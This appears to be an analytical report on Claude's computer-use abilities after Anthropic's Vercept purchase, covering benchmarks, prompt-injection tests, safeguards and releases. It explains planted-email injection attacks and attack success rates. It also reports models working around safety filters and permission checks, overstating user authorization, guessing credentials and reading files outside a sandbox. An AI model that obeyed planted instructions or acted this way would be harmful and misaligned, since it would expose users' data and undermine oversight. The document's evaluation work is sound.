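OSWorld 2.0 doesn't isolate work through the screen either. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on code and files and about the same on the screen, while GPT-5.5 spent 78% on code and files. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a cleaner test, in which agents had to complete 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra all scored 98%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to faulty browser actions.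 Most of the remaining errors were misread values, which the models usually failed to report. Claude therefore has no visible lead on ordinary office work through the screen over models from companies that didn't buy Vercept.

### Can the purchase take credit for the gains?

Claude's failure rate did fall faster after the sale, at first sight. If failures drop from $f_1$ to $f_2$ in $t$ months, the time it takes to halve them at that pace is

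$$T = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (f_1/f_2)}.$$

In the official results, the failure rate fell from 64.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27.9% with Sonnet 4.6 a year later, a halving time of about ten months. By Anthropic's own figures, it then fell from 27.5% with Sonnet 4.6 to 15.0% with Fable 5 in just under four months, a halving time of about four months.

Most of this acceleration could come from the new test setup. If the new setup raised Fable 5's score as much as it raised Mythos Preview's, Fable 5 would have scored about 79% under the old one. The failure rate would then have fallen only to 20.8%, and its halving time would be about nine months, almost the same as before the sale. Even that figure may overstate the pace of progress after the sale, because Fable 5 belongs to a more capable class of model than Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 also appeared little more than three months after the Vercept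 team arrived, so the team had limited time to influence it.

A fairer method compares Claude's gain with that of a company that didn't buy Vercept. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, is a convenient choice because XLANG Lab tested its Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and its successor, K2.6, in April. Claude's extra gain is

$$(86.0 - 72.1) - (73.1 - 63.3) = 13.9 - 9.8 = 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

All four scores are uncertain, and this difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it is consistent with no extra gain. Claude also had about a month longer to improve. But the test is too small to rule out a contribution of a few points from Vercept.

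The best evidence that Claude improved more than rival models comes from later in the year. When XLANG Lab ran OSWorld 2.0 in June, Opus 4.8 missed 45.2% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 missed 50.5%. By November, Opus 5.5 missed 12.8% on OSWorld 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra missed 20.5%. Claude went from missing about 10% less credit than OpenAI's model to missing about 38% less, and Vercept's researchers had had time to contribute by then. But the November figures are Anthropic's and come from a different version of the test. Claude was also ahead of OpenAI on the official table in July 2025, when Vercept was still a competitor.

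Anthropic also made many other changes to these models. It reported that Opus 5 had improved in coding, long office tasks and scientific reasoning as well as computer use, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding, reasoning and vision among Fable 5.2's improvements. All of these could raise a score on OSWorld. For example, a model that codes better can do more of a task in code instead of through the screen, and one that reasons better makes fewer planning mistakes.

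If Vercept's team had a large effect of its own, computer use should have improved more than abilities the team had little reason to work on. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the gap between Claude's score and a perfect score shrank by 35% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. It shrank by 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 31% on FrontierSWE, a test of software engineering, and by 46% on a test of scientific research. Computer use is in the middle of that range, as one would expect if most of its gain came from general improvement in the model.

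## Tests with hostile instructions and risky actions

Nothing on the screen in OSWorld's tasks is meant to mislead the agent. On a real computer, strangers write some of the text the agent reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, email or file in the hope that an agent will mistake it for its user's instructions.

Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

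A language model receives the user's request and the screen's contents as parts of one input. Training can teach it to treat them differently, but no firm barrier stops the words in a screenshot from influencing its next action. An agent that works through an API has the same weakness, but its developer can leave out the command for sending email, whereas an agent with a mouse and keyboard can use any program available to it.

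A more skilled agent can do more harm when it follows a planted instruction. Suppose the instruction takes ten steps to carry out. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it in $0.8^{10}$ of cases, or about 11%, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it in about 82%. The better agent would have to follow such instructions between seven and eight times less often to keep the risk the same. People also give a capable agent access to more of their accounts, so each successful attack can do more harm.

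### Attacks on Claude through the screen

Anthropic tests Claude with Shade, an attack program made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade plants an instruction, then uses the model's response to refine its next attempt. The computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and Shade gets 200 attempts at each.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against models that could reason at length before acting. The results for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Those for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. The rest come from Anthropic.

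| Claude model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, no added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | – | 11 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

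VentureBeat gives the last figure for Opus 4.6 as 78.6%, which is 11 of 14. Safeguards reduced it to 57.1%, or 8 of 14.

Claude has clearly become harder to fool since the Vercept purchase. Attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Sonnet 5 as against Sonnet 4.6, which is the fairest comparison because both belong to the same class of model. Only two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September and has since replaced with Fable 5.2. That isn't meaningfully better than the result for Opus 5, where five succeeded. The comparisons with the February models are rough because Gray Swan may have changed its attacker since then.

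The largest drop came with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's report compared that model with Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.7, so the report probably dates from before Opus 4.7 came out in April. By then Vercept's staff had been at Anthropic for a few weeks at most, so they can't have contributed much to the model. Fable 5 then did worse than Mythos Preview, so progress since the sale hasn't been steady.

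The safeguards in this test are probes, programs that inspect what the model is about to read and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. They helped Sonnet 5 somewhat but made no difference to Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. In a similar test on coding, they cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. Planted instructions may be harder to detect in a screenshot than in text, but so few computer-use attacks succeeded against the newest models even without probes that any benefit would have been hard to measure.

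Anthropic tests browsing separately, in 110 environments with ten attempts at each. Attackers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on newer models running in Claude Cowork. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.04% for Fable 5, 2.09% for Opus 5 and 0.28% for Sonnet 5. With auto mode, which adds the probes and a filter on the agent's actions, none succeeded against Fable 5.1.

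None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, but the ten attempts in each environment have much in common, so it is safer to count the 110 environments instead. If attacks could succeed in 2.7% of environments like these, a test of 110 would still find none about one time in twenty ($0.973^{110} \approx 0.05$).

Most of the attacks that succeeded without safeguards did so after a safety filter had passed the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter does this when a request looks like hacking or dangerous biology. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the browser attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About 17% of the attempts it handled succeeded, compared with under 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself. The attempts that triggered the filter may have been more dangerous to begin with, but users who choose Fable 5.1 don't always get its protection.

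Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste in themselves. This mistake is understandable because pasted text arrives in the user's message, where instructions normally appear. In October, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported a large improvement in Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheap model for quick, repetitive work.

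Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse harmful requests from users. It tested them without the safeguards it adds in its products, using 112 harmful computer-use tasks such as unauthorized data collection. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 85.7% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. In Anthropic's later tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can evidently be good at operating a computer and resisting planted text but still carry out harmful requests.

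### Why a small success rate can be misleading

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Attack attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 2.5% success rate against Fable 5 would have given Shade a 99% chance of breaching any given scenario within 200 attempts. Shade would almost certainly have breached at least 13 of the 14 scenarios, but it breached six. In the browser test, the 2.64% success rate against Fable 5.1 would have produced successes in about 26 of the 110 environments if attempts were independent, but attacks succeeded in only ten.

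A model tends to have a few weak spots and be solid elsewhere, so the formula overestimates the danger in most situations and underestimates it in a few. For someone whose daily work resembles one of the ten breached environments, the attack success rate without safeguards was 29% per attempt, not 2.64%.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances on later attempts, but repeated attempts give a company more opportunities to notice and block them. At a 1% success rate, the email sent to a thousand inboxes would fool ten agents on average. But the thousand agents may all run on the same model, so the email could fool hundreds of them or almost none. If its wording fails on one, it will probably fail on nearly all the others.

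### Claude against other companies' models

Companies' own reports don't help much in comparing models, because they cover different tests. VentureBeat compared documents from around May 2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI published a single score for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google published no injection results. Meta used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

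Gray Swan's benchmark offers a better comparison. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, using attacks from public competitions. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which try to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money. Anthropic published these results for the chance of at least one success:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
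|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another company, and attacks succeeded against most others 24% to 53% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection, while other companies' public versions may have included similar protection. Anthropic may have had more practice against this style of attack because it also uses Gray Swan's tools. That could explain part of Claude's lead, though probably not all of a lead this large.

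Fable 5.1 was still most vulnerable to attack in computer use, the area most relevant to Vercept's researchers. Attackers succeeded there 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the model called tools directly.

### From staged attacks to real ones

A stronger attacker can change these results substantially. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 had been more robust than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker but was less robust against the new one, which succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts. Anthropic considers the new attacker far more powerful than a realistic one, but Fable 5.1's 0.07% attack success rate in computer use might also rise a great deal against a more thoroughly trained attacker.

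New attacks have had a smaller effect elsewhere. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that Gray Swan's attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. On the later version of Gray Swan's benchmark, that success rate was 4.8% for the same model. In the later browser test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

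Outside researchers can also find what a commissioned test misses. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) then reported success rates of 60% to 80% for an attack designed for that setup. The sample was small, and the target was Anthropic's coding tool, not its computer use. But even a few successes prove that a weakness exists, which 720 failed attempts could not rule out.

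In some ways the tests are harsher than real life. Shade has information about each scenario and gets 200 attempts at it, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks discovery with every attempt. Anthropic's results are probably a fair guide to how Claude handles crude attacks copied to many people, but a poor one to what a patient attacker could do to one valuable target. They also don't show how often people will attack agents, which depends on how much money attackers can steal through them.

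### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when nobody is trying to trick it. It might delete a folder when asked to tidy up, or change a setting to get past an obstacle. Anthropic tests for this by running its models through thousands of simulated situations. It reports that Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given.

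Fable 5.1 ignored explicit restrictions less often than earlier models, but was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In these cases the model was trying to finish its task, and Anthropic found no sign that it had goals of its own.

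Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. But an agent may produce 100 responses in one long task, so if the cases were spread evenly, up to about 1% of such tasks could include one. The true figure is probably lower, since several cases may come from the same task.

Anthropic traced a related problem to training. Some of its training environments for computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the model also began guessing them in environments outside the training set. Anthropic checked every computer-use environment and removed the faulty ones from later training.

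Capability and safety conflict directly here, because users want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong, but sometimes an agent that is denied access should stop. There is no public evidence that Vercept's staff worked on the faulty environments or on the repair, although both fall within the work they joined Anthropic to do.

Simulations can miss behavior that appears in longer or more complicated work. Anthropic acknowledges that its main behavioral test has limited coverage of very long tasks, and that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught some recent incidents. It has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. Overreach also happens in ordinary use. The programmer Simon Willison found Claude opening a window in his regular browser, which he hadn't asked it to do.

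### How well the safeguards work

Developers can require an agent to get permission for each application. An agent that may open a spreadsheet but not an email program can't forward anyone's messages, even if an attacker fools it. The protection is weaker for a browser, because one permission can cover email, banking and shopping at once. Blocking whole categories of websites or programs, such as banking, reduces some of that risk but also prevents legitimate work in those categories. No published test seems to isolate the effect of either measure, so the case for them rests mainly on this reasoning.

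Asking the user to confirm a consequential step, such as sending a message or making a payment, gives them a chance to catch both attacks and mistakes. This works only if the user reads the request, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may not read the next one carefully. Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default in its coding tool in August, replaces most of these requests with an automatic filter. Because Fable 5.1 has occasionally worked around a broken permission check, a separate program should enforce approvals instead of relying on the model to ask.

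Of these safeguards, auto mode has the best experimental support. Its probes check what the model reads, and its filter checks what the model is about to do. If each independently missed one attack in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. In the browser test, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Fable 5 from 6.04% of attempts to 0.09%. But an attack disguised as a normal part of the task could evade both, and wunderwuzzi's result shows that someone can get past them.

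Since 2024 Anthropic has advised developers to run computer use on a dedicated virtual machine, with little sensitive data and access only to the websites the task needs. This limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet, which filters can't be relied on to do. wunderwuzzi likewise recommends isolating and monitoring an agent even in auto mode. But isolation can fail, as when one of Anthropic's outside testers caught Fable 5.1 using a flaw to read files outside its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. A separate machine also doesn't protect the accounts a user logs into on it, so the added safety comes mostly from limiting what the agent can access.

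### Vercept's record on safety

When Anthropic announced the purchase, it wrote that it looks for teams that share its principles of "safety and rigor". Companies tend to say such things about teams they buy, so this is weak evidence about Vercept.

The founders' research careers support the word "rigor" reasonably well, but there is less evidence for "safety". Vy let users watch, pause and take over, and Ehsani warned them against long unsupervised runs, which was responsible advice from someone selling an agent. But Vy worked inside accounts where the user had already logged in, whereas Anthropic recommends that developers use an isolated machine. Vercept doesn't appear to have published any test of how Vy responded to planted instructions. A company of its size may have tested this privately or relied on whichever outside model did Vy's reasoning.

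Anthropic had been working on prompt injection for longer than Vercept's researchers, who probably had more to learn from Anthropic than it had to learn from them. Before the sale, Anthropic had tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and got 100 attempts per environment. It had also added new safeguards to the extension.

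## Claude's computer use in practice since the sale

On 23 March 2026, Anthropic added screen control to its own desktop programs, 26 days after it announced the Vercept purchase and two days before Vy shut down. Until then, Claude could operate a whole desktop only through software that a developer had set up. The new feature let subscribers turn on a setting that allowed Claude to open programs, click and type on their own machines. It works in Claude Cowork, for general office work, and in Claude Code, for programming.

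### What Anthropic has released

The first two dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The terminal version's date comes from The Tech Outlook's *Computer use feature now available in Claude Code CLI* (2026), the Windows date from an update by The Decoder (2026), and the recording date from Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). The month for the developers' tool comes from Mboizi's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* (2026).

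| Date in 2026 | Release | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Dispatch, which lets people give Cowork tasks from a phone | Pro and Max subscribers |
| 23 March | Screen control in Cowork and Claude Code | Pro and Max, Mac only |
| 30 March | Screen control in the terminal version of Claude Code | Pro and Max, Mac only |
| 3 April | Screen control on Windows | Pro and Max |
| 21 July | Teaching Claude a task by recording it | Pro, Max and Team |
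| August | A new version of the developers' computer use tool | Developers |

The desktop feature is still in beta. Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* lists it as available on Mac and Windows for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but not for Team or Enterprise. The terminal version is still a research preview, an earlier stage than beta, and runs only on Macs.

The developers' tool is further along than the desktop feature. Mboizi called it production-ready in August, and Anthropic now lists it as generally available through its own API and Google Cloud. One likely reason for the difference is that a developer can run Claude on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, while the desktop feature works with a person's real files and accounts.

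Gaps in record-keeping may also explain why businesses have had to wait. VentureBeat reported in March that Anthropic's audit logs for large customers didn't cover what Claude did in Cowork. One user pointed out that when an agent uses the same mouse, keyboard and screen as its owner, investigators can't easily tell later which of them did what.

### How Claude chooses a route

Claude operates the screen only as a last resort. In Cowork, it first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there isn't one, it may use a browser, either the one built into the desktop app or the user's own Chrome. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the guide to the terminal version, gives a similar order, with typed commands between the connector and the browser.

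A user might ask Claude for a sales report that draws on Slack messages, a supplier's website and an old accounts program with no connector. Claude reads the messages through the Slack connector, which takes seconds, and opens the website in a browser. It asks permission to use the accounts program, then takes a screenshot and starts clicking. It can then put the report together with code, which Anthropic runs in an isolated environment on its own servers.

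Anthropic gives speed and accuracy as the reasons for this order. Reading Slack through the screen takes much longer than using the connector and produces more errors. Part of the problem is that the terminal version of Claude Code shrinks its screenshots, which makes small targets easier to miss. A 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen goes from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887. Users can't change this size, so Anthropic suggests making text and buttons larger in the program Claude is using.

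Screen control is also harder to contain. A connector limits Claude to a fixed list of commands, but when Claude controls the mouse, it isn't isolated from the rest of the desktop. Claude must ask before using each application, yet clicking a link in an approved email program can open Chrome, which the user may not have approved. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop Chrome from opening.

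Claude Code's permissions reflect this risk. Claude may look at browsers and trading platforms through the screen but not operate them, and in terminals and code editors it may click but not type. It gets full control of other programs the user approves, though approving the Mac's file manager triggers a warning that Claude will be able to read or change any file.

This order limits how much a better screen-control team can improve Cowork overall, because Claude does much of its work by other routes. Peng's survey of well-known programs found that agents could not fully reach 28.5% of functions through an official interface, and a browser would cover some of those. The share left to screen control is also shrinking. In July Anthropic added sending email and editing files to its Microsoft 365 connector, and in September it added a Salesforce plugin. Screen control still matters a great deal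 to someone whose main program has no connector.

### Which of Vy's abilities came back

Vercept had advised Vy's users to switch to Claude. Mac users could switch without a gap, but Windows users had to wait until nine days after Vy closed. Both needed a paid plan, which started at $17 a month according to VentureBeat, whereas Vy had been free for at least some of the time it was available. Vercept had said that Vy's users included companies, but companies on Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plans still can't let Claude operate their employees' screens.

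Claude now has most of Vy's main abilities. It works in programs where the user is already logged in, runs jobs on a schedule, and lets the user stop it at any time. It can also take a command from a phone and carry it out on a computer at home, which Ehsani had only hoped Vy would do. The computer has to stay awake with the Claude app open. If the user closes their laptop, Cowork can continue other work on Anthropic's servers, but it can't click on anything on the laptop while it is asleep.

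Learning from demonstration took longer to return. Claude's Chrome extension could record and repeat browser tasks from December 2025, but Claude had no equivalent for desktop programs until July, almost four months after Vy closed.

In the new version, according to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user records the screen for up to about ten minutes while doing the task and, ideally, explaining it aloud. Claude reviews the video, clicks, typing and speech, then writes a "skill", a set of instructions that the user can read and edit before saving. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude suggests changes to that skill instead. Anthropic discards the video and sound afterward but keeps some screenshots until the user deletes the task.

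The narration helps because a recording alone doesn't show what should change the next time, a problem Vy also faced. If a bookkeeper says she picks the spreadsheet row by the invoice's date, Claude can write that rule into the skill. She can also check the rule before using it, which makes a mistake easier to catch.

Recording is available only in the Mac app. The Team plan includes recording but not screen control. A Team customer can show Claude a task in a desktop program, but Claude can repeat it only if it finds another way, such as a connector or a website.

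Vy could also save one of its own successful runs as a workflow. Anthropic's instructions don't describe a button for this, but a user could probably get much the same result by asking Claude to write up what it just did as a skill.

### What the Vercept team is known to have done

The clearest link between the team and a released product is a post on X by Ehsani, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*. She wrote that her team had shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining. She said everyone involved had worried that the acquisition would slow things down, and that the opposite had happened. The timing fits the 23 March release, which The Decoder took her to mean.

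Her statement is good evidence that the team worked on the feature, but it doesn't show how much they built. The Decoder says in one place that the feature "originates from" Vercept and in another that it is "partly built on" Vercept's technology. The second description seems more accurate. Anthropic had trained Claude to operate desktops since 2024 and already had Cowork, the Chrome extension and a system for detecting planted instructions. Less than four weeks is enough time to connect such parts and adapt them to the Mac, but not to build them all.

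Vercept had experience with that kind of work. Both Vy and the new feature run on the user's machine and need the same two Mac permissions. The team may have reused some of Vy's code or known which problems to expect. Either would have saved Anthropic time without making the model more capable.

Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed any of this. Its launch announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), doesn't mention Vercept. The acquisition announcement, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI computer use*, said the team would help in "pushing the frontiers of computer use", but that describes a plan. Weihs and Girshick don't appear to have described their work at Anthropic publicly. There seems to be no report that any of the three co-founders has left, but this is only weak evidence that they are all still there, since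 researchers often change jobs quietly.

It is tempting to credit the team with later releases that resemble Vy, but each has another plausible explanation:

- Windows support arrived 11 days after the Mac version, and Vercept had rebuilt Vy for Windows only months before. But Anthropic would have wanted a Windows version anyway.
- Recording a task closely resembles Vy's best-known feature, but Anthropic had offered recording in Chrome two months before the purchase.
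- Scheduled tasks in Cowork came out on the very day Anthropic announced the purchase, so the team can't have built them.
- Claude can now work in background windows on a Mac. Hall, in *Anthropic upgrades Claude's computer use to run in the background on Mac*, writes that OpenAI had offered this earlier in the year, so Anthropic may have been catching up with a rival.

Recording is probably the best candidate for a second contribution by the Vercept team, because few people had more experience teaching an agent desktop tasks by demonstration. But the only evidence for this is the team's background and the timing.

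### What early users found

The most detailed public trial had mixed results. John Voorhees of MacStories, a site about Apple products, tried 12 tasks through Dispatch on the day screen control came out, and VentureBeat lists the results. Claude found a screenshot on his Mac and later recalled it, summarized his latest note and latest email, listed the notes he saved that day, and added a web address to his notes. It failed to open Apple's Shortcuts app, send a screenshot by iMessage, list his Terminal sessions, list his unfinished tasks in Todoist, show a food order open in Safari, or get a web address from Safari.

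Voorhees found Dispatch slow and said any given task had about a 50/50 chance of working. He called it a step in the right direction but not reliable enough to use away from his desk.

VentureBeat's article goes too far in presenting Voorhees's results as evidence that computer use works about half the time. He was testing Dispatch, and Claude probably did most of the successful tasks through connectors or files. It isn't clear that he had turned on screen control. If he had, opening the Shortcuts app should have been one of the easier requests.

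Twelve tasks are also too few to give a precise success rate. Even if Voorhees had picked them at random from everything people might ask, six successes would be consistent with any true rate from about 21% to 79%. An agent with a true success rate of 72.5%, Sonnet 4.6's score on OSWorld, would complete six or fewer about one time in twelve. Voorhees chose the tasks himself, and a reviewer has good reason to include some that might break the product.

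The kinds of failure are more informative than the number of failures. Claude couldn't list the Todoist tasks because of an authorization error, which more accurate clicking wouldn't have fixed. OSWorld's testers set up the accounts and open the right files before the agent starts, but a real user has dozens of accounts, some of which will have expired or never been connected.

Customers' accounts in the launch coverage contain little information about screen control. VentureBeat quotes Larisa Cavallaro, an automation engineer who connected Cowork to her company's systems and got back a dashboard, an analysis of each team's efficiency and a list of priorities. Her description suggests that Claude got its information through connectors rather than screen control. Anthropic picked her testimonial, so it shows what a satisfied customer can achieve but not how common such customers are.

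User complaints can show that a problem happened but not how common it is, because people with a working product have less reason to post about it. One subscriber paying $200 a month wrote that a single Dispatch request had used 10% of their allowance. Another user reported a bug that made Claude Code fail when it tried to read several large PDF files at once.

High usage may have become less of a problem since then. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.7 at its lowest effort setting scored about as well on OSWorld as Sonnet 4.6 at its highest, while using roughly a tenth of the tokens. Opus costs more per token, so the cost saving is smaller but still large. Opus 4.7 came out in April, so Vercept's staff had little time to affect it.

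Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many people use screen control, how often their tasks succeed, or how often they take back control. It has this information in some form, since it asks users for feedback and runs the servers used to choose each action. Comparing these figures before and after each new model would give better evidence of practical improvement than any review.

There also seems to be no public record of a serious accident caused by the desktop feature. That is mildly reassuring after more than eight months, but Anthropic tells people to keep Claude away from banking, medical and legal work, where accidents would be worst. Some accidents may go unnoticed or be mistaken for the user's own.

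### Time, logins and supervision

A benchmark score counts finished tasks, but a user also cares about how much of their own time each one takes. The earlier calculation for Vy assumed that the user could do other work while the agent ran. Suppose instead that the agent runs for $r$ minutes and keeps the user from working for a fraction $b$ of that time, because it has taken over the mouse or needs watching. With $h$ for the minutes the job takes by hand, $a$ for the minutes spent explaining and checking it, and $p$ for the chance of success, the agent saves time on average if

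$$a + b\,r + (1-p)\,h < h, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a + b\,r}{h}.$$

Suppose a job takes ten minutes by hand, while giving it to Claude takes two minutes of explaining and checking, plus 15 minutes for Claude to do it. If the user can do other things during those 15 minutes, Claude needs to succeed more than 20% of the time to save time on average. If the user loses half of the 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 95%. If the user loses all of them, Claude can't save time even if it always succeeds.

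Background windows and Dispatch may therefore have helped users more than a gain of several points on OSWorld would have. On macOS 15 or later, Claude now leaves the pointer and keyboard alone, generally waits if the user is typing, and asks before taking over the full screen. Anthropic describes background work only for Macs, so Windows users probably still have to give up the mouse. Dispatch avoids the problem on both systems because the user is away from the computer.

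Anthropic promotes Dispatch as a way to have Claude use the computer while the user is away, but on its help page it advises people to monitor Claude's work, especially at first. Users who follow that advice lose much of the time saved. Claude also has to stop at each new application until the user approves it, and a user on a train may not see the request.

Anthropic warned at launch that complex tasks sometimes need a second attempt, which also takes up the user's time. In Anthropic's tests, the 4.6 models succeeded equally often at medium and high effort when they could retry, so repeating a task can raise the success rate with little extra computation. But someone has to notice that the first attempt failed, and may have to clean up files or forms that an unfinished attempt left behind before trying again.

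Unexpected windows cause failures that tests of clicking can't detect. For example, some drop-down menus belong to the operating system and don't appear in a screenshot of the browser page. Claude can't see these menus, so it seems to fail at a simple choice. Anthropic recommends using the keyboard or code instead. The developer documentation also warns that Claude is less reliable in niche programs or when using several programs at once, and that scrolling has no effect in some applications.

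On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the best Claude score in the official OSWorld results. Anthropic suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July, so users had to rely on models with lower scores for almost three weeks.

Long jobs across several programs are harder than short ones, in both tests and everyday use. OSWorld 2.0 reported this as its main finding, Anthropic has given similar warnings, and Ehsani had given Vy's users similar advice. The results for simple office work seem to conflict, since Claude Opus 5.5 completed 98% of Artificial Analysis's browser tasks while Voorhees succeeded only half the time. But Voorhees tested a March release on a Mac full of his own accounts, and Artificial Analysis tested a September model on documents prepared for the test. The newer model, the tidier setting or both could explain the gap.

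Repeating Voorhees's 12 tasks with a current model would help separate these explanations, but only a large change would be convincing. If three of his six failures became successes and nothing else changed, that could easily be luck, because three changes would all be improvements one time in eight even if improvements and setbacks were equally likely. A trial of a hundred ordinary tasks, chosen in advance and run on people's own computers, would show much more about whether Claude has become more useful since the sale.

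## What similar purchases and studies of acquired teams show

Anthropic bought at least six companies between December 2025 and October 2026. Vercept was the only one whose main product clearly competed with one of Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's other purchases

Bun and Stainless were both suppliers to Anthropic. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, makes software that runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code depends on it. Anthropic said it would keep Bun open source. Stainless makes tools that generate software development kits (SDKs), packages of code that help programmers use an API. According to Anthropic (2026), Stainless had generated all of Anthropic's official SDKs since the early days of its API, and hundreds of other companies also relied on Stainless.

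Anthropic bought Stainless in May 2026 to improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools. Stainless's founder said the team would keep doing the same kind of work, but the announcement included no commitment to Stainless's other customers. Within three months, Anthropic had bought expertise in operating other companies' software both through the screen (Vercept) and through APIs (Stainless). If the Stainless team succeeds, fewer of Claude's tasks will require the screen-based methods the Vercept team works on.

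Anthropic also bought two biotechnology companies. It reportedly paid about $400 million for Coefficient Bio, far more than Vercept had ever raised. In October it bought Mithril Medicine, which was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) reports that Mithril's only full-time employee had used Claude to run experiments across 11 contract laboratories. He took one treatment from an idea to results in mice in under 18 months. Unlike Vercept, whose product competed with Claude, Mithril gave Anthropic a demonstration of what Claude can do.

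Anthropic also bought Opaque Systems in October. Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware protects it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). The technology could eventually help protect the screenshots an agent takes, but there is no sign that Anthropic bought the company for this reason.

Ode, a services company that Anthropic set up with finance firms, bought Fractional AI in May and Casper Studios in August, according to Millward (2026) in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Fractional's co-founders now lead Ode, so at least one acquired team got considerable authority.

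As Anthropic's valuation rose, purchases like these became cheaper for its existing owners. Fortune (2026) puts the valuation at $183 billion in December 2025 and nearly $1 trillion by June. To buy a company for $100 million in new shares, the owners would have given up about 0.05% of Anthropic at the first valuation and 0.01% at the second.

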